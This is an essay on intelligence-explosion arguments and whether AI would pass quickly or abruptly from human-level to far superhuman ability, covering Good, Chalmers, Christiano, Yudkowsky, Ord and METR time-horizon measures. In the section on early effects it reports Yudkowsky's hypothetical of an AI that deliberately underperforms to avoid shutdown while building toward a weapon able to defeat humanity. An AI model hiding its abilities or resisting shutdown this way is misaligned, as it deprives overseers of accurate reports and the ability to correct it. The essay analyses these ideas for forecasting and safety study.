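# Would an intelligence explosion skip the intermediate stages? Non-linear technological progress and the case for a sharp transition

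## The claim and the terms needed to state it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI development so much that their abilities far exceed the human level within a short time. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without human participation. Some writers also expect a sharp transition, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman with no intermediate stage. This is a stronger claim, though people often conflate the two. An explosion could pass through intermediate stages very quickly, so the case for a sharp transition needs everything that the case for an explosion needs, plus a reason to think that those stages would be skipped.

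### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "then unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

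The first step follows from Good's definition, because a machine that beats everybody at everything intellectual also beats everybody at designing machines. But that step yields one better machine, and an explosion requires a long series of them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves the repetition implicit. The first AI has to create a second, the second a third, and so on.

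The passage does not specify how much each machine improves on the one before. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. If every generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. A series of machines that each design a better one therefore does not always lead to an explosion.

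Good gives no durations either, so the passage is consistent with each generation taking a week or thirty years. He also assumes that machines could become much more intelligent than the first ultraintelligent one. The most important gap for the question of intermediate stages is that his argument begins with a machine that is already far superhuman. It does not address how AI gets from roughly human ability to that point, or whether people would have time to notice the stages on the way.

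### How later writers filled the gaps

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, added a claim about speed. Vinge argued that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with natural selection. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be faster than humans by a similar margin. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, while Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

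Vinge's essay describes a less abrupt transition than its reputation suggests. Vinge predicted years of symptoms beforehand, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He thought the event itself would probably still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. He had only analogies for what might happen a month or a day later.

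Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), written for the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made abruptness a claim in its own right. It contrasted a slow takeoff, which takes months or years to get past the human level, with a hard takeoff, which takes weeks or hours to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky planned around a hard takeoff partly out of engineering caution, as a bridge designer assumes heavier traffic than anyone expects, but he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. His *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) added an argument against a gradual middle course, which was that a process that improves itself should either level off or accelerate explosively.

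That view had opponents from early on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual transition, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later became the best-known defender of a more continuous path.

Chalmers did the most to turn the idea into an argument that can be checked step by step. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step holds "absent defeaters", such as disasters, deliberate prevention, or lack of interest in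 building the next system.

The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He finds it fairly plausible, and thinks a small gain in ability might well lead to a larger one in the next generation, but he names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He defines "soon" as "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. The argument could therefore succeed and still leave thirty years between AI+ and AI++, which is long enough to count as an intermediate stage.

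By 2026 the discussion had moved to a more concrete setting in the research departments of AI companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

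In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), most of them economists, reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They also object to Good's "unquestionably", because even if AI can do all the research by itself, new ideas may get harder to find, or some other input may hold up progress. The looser definition is more useful for asking about intermediate stages, since AI could far surpass the human level without its capabilities becoming infinite.

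### What goes around the loop

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems, which includes devising and coding training methods, preparing data, and running experiments. It requires people and computing power (compute). Companies use training compute to make models, experimental compute to try out ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those used to do AI R&D.

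Part of the output is capability, or how well an AI system performs on some range of tasks. Capability is always relative to a chosen measure. Chalmers points out that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore insists on measures that fit the ordinary idea of intelligence reasonably well, which helps but leaves room for dispute. He also warns that one ability could explode without others doing so. For example, a runaway increase in programming skill need not bring an equal increase in the ability to settle social problems.

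Algorithmic efficiency is easier to define. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. A simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

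In this loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They focus on software because a company can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, while hardware improvements take years of manufacturing and construction.

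### Growth, and how feedback can fail to explode

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates different kinds of growth with bonds. Suppose an investor buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments. The total received grows linearly, by the same amount every year. If the investor instead puts every payment into more bonds at the same 5%, the money grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and doubles about every 14 years.

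Super-exponential growth requires the interest rate itself to keep rising, so that the balance eventually overtakes every exponential. Suppose the rate doubles whenever the balance doubles, with interest added continuously. The first doubling still takes about 14 years, but the next takes 7, the one after that three and a half, and the balance passes every finite sum within 28 years. Growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed date is called singular.

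A standard equation, which Ord uses as a starting point, covers most of these cases:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *k* is a positive constant, and the exponent *p* (the letter varies between papers) expresses how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is linear when *p* = 0, exponential when *p* = 1, and singular when *p* is above 1. Ord shows that this division is partly an artefact of the equation, because other equations give growth that outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. He also doubts that anyone working on these models believes capability would literally become infinite. The growth of a real process slows at some point, and the whole history then looks like an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off at a ceiling. The practical question is how far above the human level capability will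 be when growth starts to slow.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. In the equation, this happens whenever *p* is above 0. When *p* is between 0 and 1, each improvement helps with the next, but the percentage growth rate still falls over time, so feedback alone does not imply an explosion.

This matters because feedback loops are common. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies have some feedback, and Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which power the tools for designing better chips. Yet in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Similarly, Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to show that an explosion will occur, because an explosion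 requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for a sharp transition looks like this:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Better AI makes further improvement come faster, by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
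3. The loop is quick compared with human institutions.
4. No limit binds near the human level.

Therefore AI passes from roughly human ability to far superhuman ability with no usable middle.

The first premise is already partly true. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, though they still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can finish. It is less clear whether "most" is enough, because a few tasks that only humans can do might hold up the rest. The evidence is in "Research that is only partly automated" and "What measurements inside AI companies show".

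Premise 2 is roughly Chalmers's proportionality thesis with the difficulty of research added, and most of the technical argument is about this premise. "Earlier tools that helped make better tools" covers possible precedents, and "Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster" covers the mathematics and the estimates.

Good left out Premise 3, and Chalmers's timescale of decades does not establish it. Without it, people might still live alongside moderately superhuman AI for a generation, even if all the other premises held. Whether it holds depends on factors such as how long a training run takes, discussed in "How long one round of improvement takes".

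Chalmers supports premise 4 by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound on intelligence. That seems right, but a shortage of compute or data could still stop progress near the human level, even if much higher intelligence is possible. The evidence is in the sections "Whether intelligence has a threshold where ability jumps" and "S-curves and sudden jumps in the history of technology".

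The meaning of the remaining part, the conclusion, depends heavily on the word "usable". Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would bring larger jumps in capability from one released model to the next, so that society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. Vinge's essay allows for years of visible symptoms before the event and a runaway afterwards. A world could match either description without matching the other, and the section "What 'no intermediate stages' can mean" distinguishes these possibilities.

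## What "no intermediate stages" can mean

The claim that AI will pass from roughly human to far superhuman ability with nothing in between can mean at least four things:

- *A jump:* one AI system is roughly human-level, and the next one that anybody builds is far superhuman. No system in between ever exists.
- *Brief stages:* systems in between do exist, but better ones replace them too quickly for people to study them, adapt to them or use them to prepare.
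- *No early effects:* AI has no large effects on the world until it is already far superhuman.
- *No resting level:* from roughly human ability upwards, there is no level at which progress would settle for years unless somebody stopped it on purpose.

Each item on the list can be true while the others are false. People probably treat them as one claim because several can be true at once. If a laboratory switched on a human-level AI in the morning and, after many small improvements, had a superintelligence by the evening, every item except the jump would be true.

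Suppose AI reaches roughly human ability and stays there for fifteen years, while businesses everywhere adopt it and the economy booms. Then a company discovers a new method, and its next system is far superhuman. This is a jump, but it fits none of the other meanings on the list. There are no stages between the two systems, so there are no brief ones. The large effects came years earlier, and progress paused at the human level. If the new method instead leads to a thousand small improvements within a week, the stages exist but are brief, and there is no jump.

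Early effects could also be missing for reasons unrelated to speed. For example, AI might improve a little every year for decades, apart from a pause of several years at a moderately superhuman level, while secrecy or the law keeps it inside a few laboratories. Researchers would have time to study every version, but the rest of the world would notice little until somebody put a far superhuman version to work. In a final case, capability doubles every five years without slowing down, and everyone uses each new version as it arrives. Even without a pause, people would have years to get used to each stage, and the effects would begin early.

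These differences affect how people can prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a gradual transition lets people test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and get governments involved, while a sudden one requires all the safety work to be ready in advance, without trial and error. The secret-laboratory case falls between the two, because the developers get their trial and error but governments get no warning. If a company builds ten successive systems but releases only the first and the last, the public sees a jump where the company's staff saw gradual progress.

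The usual terms for takeoff speed obscure these differences. According to the research project AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories reflect how brief the stages are. Christiano instead defines a slow takeoff by its early effects, so the same course of events can be slow in his sense and much faster in Bostrom's.

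### Large effects beforehand

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, turned the question of early effects into a test. He predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year one. World output now grows nearly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano therefore expects the economy to grow roughly seven times as fast as it does now for a period before growth becomes more extreme. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided it did not shrink in the other three.

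Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will probably build it first. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Competition supports both claims, because companies that want useful AI will not leave a simple and very valuable improvement unused for years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

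Yudkowsky's replies, as the same post recounts them, attack different parts of this. Two of them grant for the sake of argument that AI improves smoothly, but deny that the economy would show it. The first is that regulation can delay AI's economic effects. AI that can drive may well exist years before superintelligence, but driverless cars need government approval, which can be slow, while a dangerous AI does not need approval. The second is that an AI might hide its abilities. Suppose an AI's IQ doubles every six months, is now 200, and would have to reach 800 before the AI could build a weapon that could defeat humanity. If the AI expects people to switch it off once they know how close it is, its best strategy is to appear less able than it is for a year. Economic growth during that year would be lower than the AI's real abilities would allow.

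If these replies work, they show only that early effects could be missing, not that the stages themselves would be missing or brief. In the regulation case, the stages might last for years and be publicly visible. The regulation reply is also weaker for software than for cars, because a company can often start using a better AI without anyone's approval.

Yudkowsky's other replies dispute that a slightly worse version matters. He compares AI to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor that destroyed slightly less of a city, and to the step from chimpanzees to humans (discussed in "Whether intelligence has a threshold where ability jumps"). When Christiano argues that AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre version might come only a month earlier, or an hour. Here he concedes that the stage exists but disputes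 how long it lasts.

He supports it with nuclear chain reactions, where the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has practically died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. So a tiny improvement in the ingredients can make an enormous difference to the result. The post questions whether the comparison carries over to AI. A reaction below the threshold of 1 dies out because neutrons are lost, but an AI keeps the improvements it has already made. On that view, any AI that can keep improving itself is above the threshold, and what matters is how long each improvement takes.

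The output test also has a problem that does not depend on regulators or deceptive machines. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI could develop gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to have a major effect on output until just before it becomes transformative. Output would then take off quickly even though the technology had progressed slowly. A reply to the post considers the case where AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens as AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Four years before that, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total rose from just over one unit to two. With a little ordinary human growth added, that is a four-year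 doubling, and it comes before the one-year doubling, as Christiano predicts.

However, it only just does. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, and AI would have added only about 12% to world output over the preceding four years. The curve for AI output is equally smooth in both cases. Under these assumptions, the result depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of about three per year, which is a question of speed rather than missing stages.

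### A continuous curve passes through every level

If capability rises continuously from one level to another, it must pass through every level in between, however steep the curve is. This follows from the intermediate value theorem. So anyone who expects continuous progress has to accept that the intermediate levels exist, and can only claim that they are brief, that they have little effect, or that progress does not pause at any of them. Of the meanings listed, only a jump implies that there are no intermediate levels.

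Strictly speaking, AI capability rises in separate steps, because people build one system after another. If the steps are small, the rise is close enough to continuous for most purposes. The dispute over jumps is about whether a single step could go from roughly human to far superhuman capability.

A continuous course can still be alarming. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. The post describes a forecast published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and another one to twelve months to get to AI that far surpasses people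 at almost every cognitive task. This forecast has no sudden jumps, but it may not leave room for four full years of visible boom, because "could do" only means that the AI is capable enough in principle, before anyone has adapted it to a particular business.

The extreme case is growth like that of the investment whose interest rate doubles whenever the balance does, so that each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the *n*th takes

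$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\ \text{years}$$

and however many doublings there are, together they take less than two years.

| Doubling | Capability afterwards, compared with the start | Time this doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 1 year |
| 2nd | 4 times | 6 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 23 days |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 17 hours |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 1 minute |

Ord gives a version of this example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who offered a reason for the halving. If AI systems did the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed at which they worked, and so halve the time needed for the next doubling. Ord doubts that a real process could follow the curve to its end, because each round of improvement probably has some minimum duration (see "How long one round of improvement takes").

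The table includes every level, but whether a level is useful depends on who wants to use it. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law can use only one stage, while engineers who can test a new system in a day can use nine. The time available also depends on where on the curve AI reaches the human level. If that happens at the start, people have a year with systems between one and two times as capable as themselves. If it happens after the tenth doubling, all progress beyond the human level takes place in the next 17 hours.

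The same curve passes Christiano's test if world output follows it. Output doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one, which is the order he predicts. A process can therefore count as a slow takeoff by his definition even if its last million-fold increase in capability takes less than a day. This is a good reason not to treat evidence for early effects as evidence that the later stages will be long.

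By construction, this curve also never levels off. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving process should either level off or accelerate explosively, with little in between, which is partly an argument for this reading. His argument doesn't settle where the process would level off if it did. Ord lists ceilings that may be well below the limits of intelligence. For example, the best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible use of the same computing power, and some shortcoming of the first AI in the series might stop progress early. If the ceiling were moderately above the human level, AI could reach it within a day and then stay there for years. The stages on the way would have been too brief to use, but society would still have a long time with moderately superhuman AI.

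### How a stage depends on the measure

Chalmers's warning that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another applies to stages as well. Chess is the clearest example. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly linearly, by a similar number of points each year. But as Ord points out, an Elo rating is just the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, which has the property that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. So if a program gains 50 points a year and plays against a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start, its progress looks like this (leaving out draws):

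| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program playing the same games. Its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, but seems to level off in the chance of winning as that approaches 100%.

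If one system is better than a second and worse than a third in Elo, it is also between them in odds, and its release date is the same. Changing the scale therefore does not affect whether an intermediate system exists or how many months separate two particular systems. It does affect how large a step appears, and so whether the step is large enough to call a jump. Even super-exponential growth can disappear on a different scale, because a quantity can grow faster than every exponential while its logarithm does not.

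Disagreement gets worse when two measures track different things rather than the same thing on different scales. Yudkowsky argues that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time in the ways they cared about. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything. The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar point there about language models, whose scores at predicting text improved smoothly, though nobody could tell from them in advance what score would make a model useful. Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. He was happy to predict gradual progress in the jobs AI does, in what people pay for it or on any existing benchmark, and he was sceptical of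 a discontinuity that nobody could express as a change in something measurable. That seems a fair demand, though the important thresholds may still be visible only in hindsight.

A measure can even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. If a machine does one job an hour and 99% of the jobs succeed, it fails about once every 100 hours. At 99.9% it fails about every 1,000 hours, and at 99.99% about every 10,000. If it became perfectly reliable, the mean time between failures would be infinite, though the success rate would have risen only from 99.99% to 100%. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity like this, which comes from the choice of measure rather than from the thing measured.

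Something similar applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The curve has the form

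$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of 1. A model with a four-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks.

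Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The horizon does not measure how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security. According to one of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), horizons measured by the same method are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

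The same developer thinks there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do a task of any length, and that the horizon must therefore start to grow super-exponentially at some point. On a graph this would look like an explosion. But Ord notes that the time horizon behaves like a mean time between failures, and that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. A near-vertical rise in time horizons is therefore weak evidence that AI has skipped any stage of intelligence, because the AI might only have gone from nearly reliable to reliable. The horizon is also a poor guide to early effects because, as METR points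 out, doubling it does not double the share of work that people can hand over.

A jump between two successive models could also go unnoticed. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, a gap of about two years of progress at seven months per doubling. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. But in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so above that level it cannot tell a modest improvement from a very large one.

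## Whether intelligence has a threshold where ability jumps

Even if people built every AI system themselves, with no self-improvement, a modest change in design could produce a true jump in ability from one version to the next. For such a jump to take AI from roughly human to far superhuman, there would have to be a threshold near the human level where a small improvement turns a system that can do little into one that can do a great deal. The best-known reason to expect such a threshold is that our own ancestors seem to have crossed one as they evolved.

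### From chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same overall anatomy, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If a small biological change made such a difference to what a species could do, a small change to an AI might make a similar difference.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a more careful version. He argues that most of the difference must lie in how the brain works rather than in its size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an early hominid's brain had only needed to grow fourfold, *Homo sapiens* would probably have evolved much sooner.

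He then infers the value of extra intelligence from the growth of the brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking had little value, natural selection would favor keeping the energy saving, and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so more thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. He admits that these fossils are arbitrary markers, and that his case for steady progress rests on a loose reading of tools, campfires and throat shapes.

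Perhaps improvements did get harder, but selection for intelligence also became more intense and hid the difficulty. Yudkowsky's answer uses two results from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population of *N* individuals, and if it does spread, it takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}\ \text{generations}$$

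In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% fitness advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance is 0.2% and the time is about 18,000 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, so if the fitness benefit of each successive improvement in intelligence had fallen steeply, few improvements would have evolved. This limits how steeply the fitness benefits could have fallen, but not how steeply the gains in intelligence did. Yudkowsky notes that the two could differ if, for example, everyone preferred to mate with whoever seemed cleverest.

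All of this is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, which is not quite the same as evidence for a jump. On Yudkowsky's own reading, hominid brains improved roughly in line with the selection applied to them. The intermediate species existed, and *Homo erectus* lasted for well over a million years. Human power grew suddenly, but long after human anatomy had changed. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Human evolution therefore seems to have gone through a long series of stages that had few effects on the rest of the world, rather than skipping a stage.

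### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main objection is that evolution selects for reproduction in the present environment, not for anything like a technological civilisation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discusses this objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Whatever is being selected for tends to change smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. An ape slightly better at passing on knowledge might have had hardly any more children, so there was little selection for that ability until late. AI companies select for usefulness from the beginning, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

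AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better than earlier hominids at what evolution was actually selecting for. If they are not, someone who selected for human-like success could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable.

Ngo replies by asking why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is Christiano's, that evolution neglected it, and a 15% chance that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily. The remaining 40% goes to the possibility that culture isn't much use until a species is already good at other things. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The average number of attempts before the chain of copying breaks is

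$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 10 when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%. A steady improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more useful within a short stretch. If AI has a threshold like this, companies could run into it even though they select for usefulness at every step. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep alive may still rise gradually.

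Ngo also doubts that AI researchers are so good at finding simple improvements. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), much of the field dismissed neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, so a late discovery may have a bigger effect than an early one. Companies may also select for whatever they can easily measure and hope that more general ability follows, which would make their position similar to evolution's. Even so, Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible, though far from fully convincing, and says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

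Another reply, *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, points out that evolution moves in small steps. If those steps led to a rapid rise in intelligence, then small changes must produce large gains in some parts of the space of possible minds, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter answers that evolution may have begun selecting for general intelligence very late and then made quick, continuous progress. I don't see how we could use the fossil record to tell which explanation is right, so the human case seems to me weak evidence either way.

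### Hanson, Yudkowsky and accumulated knowledge

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that a mind is powerful mostly because of its content, meaning the huge stock of facts, skills and methods it can draw on. He thought humans pulled ahead of other apes because they could pass that stock on and add to it. An AI project with one brilliant insight about design would still need the content, and other people would have produced most of it. The project would therefore be unlikely to leap far ahead of everyone else.

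If the ability to share knowledge was the threshold, humans have already crossed it, and AI cannot get the same gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously and imagines a society whose members pass on only 1% of what they learn. A thousand such people might achieve more than a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand people who shared everything might not outdo a hundred million who shared 1%, in which case most of the benefit would come from starting to share at all. But he also observes that the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have brought larger returns than either. AI systems could also copy entire skills, or themselves, so humans may be only a little way past the threshold.

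Quintin Pope also doubts that AI will repeat the human pattern. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the argument that because evolution built human minds that then learned far faster than evolution could, AI training will also produce something that outpaces the training process. Pope attributes the human take-off to a peculiarity of biology. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and culture let humans pass it on, but AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate.

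Modern language models also complicate Hanson's position. They learn from a large part of everything people have written, so they start with the content that humans took thousands of years to accumulate. They can't gain it a second time, which counts against a repeat of the human jump. But one company can now give a new design most of that content in one training run, so the need for content holds back a leading project less than Hanson expected.

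Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and concluded that it would double in size every few months. Yudkowsky objected that the model allowed for more minds but not for larger, faster or better-designed ones. No researcher has ever had three times the usual brain volume, so there is no economic data on what one would achieve. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who forecasts from precedent picks a different one. Hanson compares AI with the arrival of farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips. This is a real weakness of forecasting from precedent, although Yudkowsky concedes that detailed causal models are hard to fit to so little data.

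### A nuclear pile going critical

Yudkowsky illustrates thresholds with the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Their reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, with a rod inside that absorbed neutrons. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the multiplication factor described earlier, here applied to neutrons. As the team pulled the rod out six inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered another twelve inches, and this time the level kept rising. Although *k* was only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

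The pile shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce a different kind of behaviour. The readings had settled after every previous step, but this time they kept rising. The pile also shows that crossing a threshold does not determine how fast things happen afterwards. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken under two seconds.

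Fermi's nuclear pile doesn't show that AI has a threshold, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance where the pile's threshold would be. For AI, nobody has an agreed equivalent of *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, or a way to show that it passes 1 near the human level.

Nor did the neutron level itself jump. It passed through every value on the way up, and it gave warning. Below the threshold, each neutron from an outside source leads to a total of

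$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons, counting itself. This is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so the readings climb more and more steeply as the threshold approaches. The formula is the same as the one for chains of copying.

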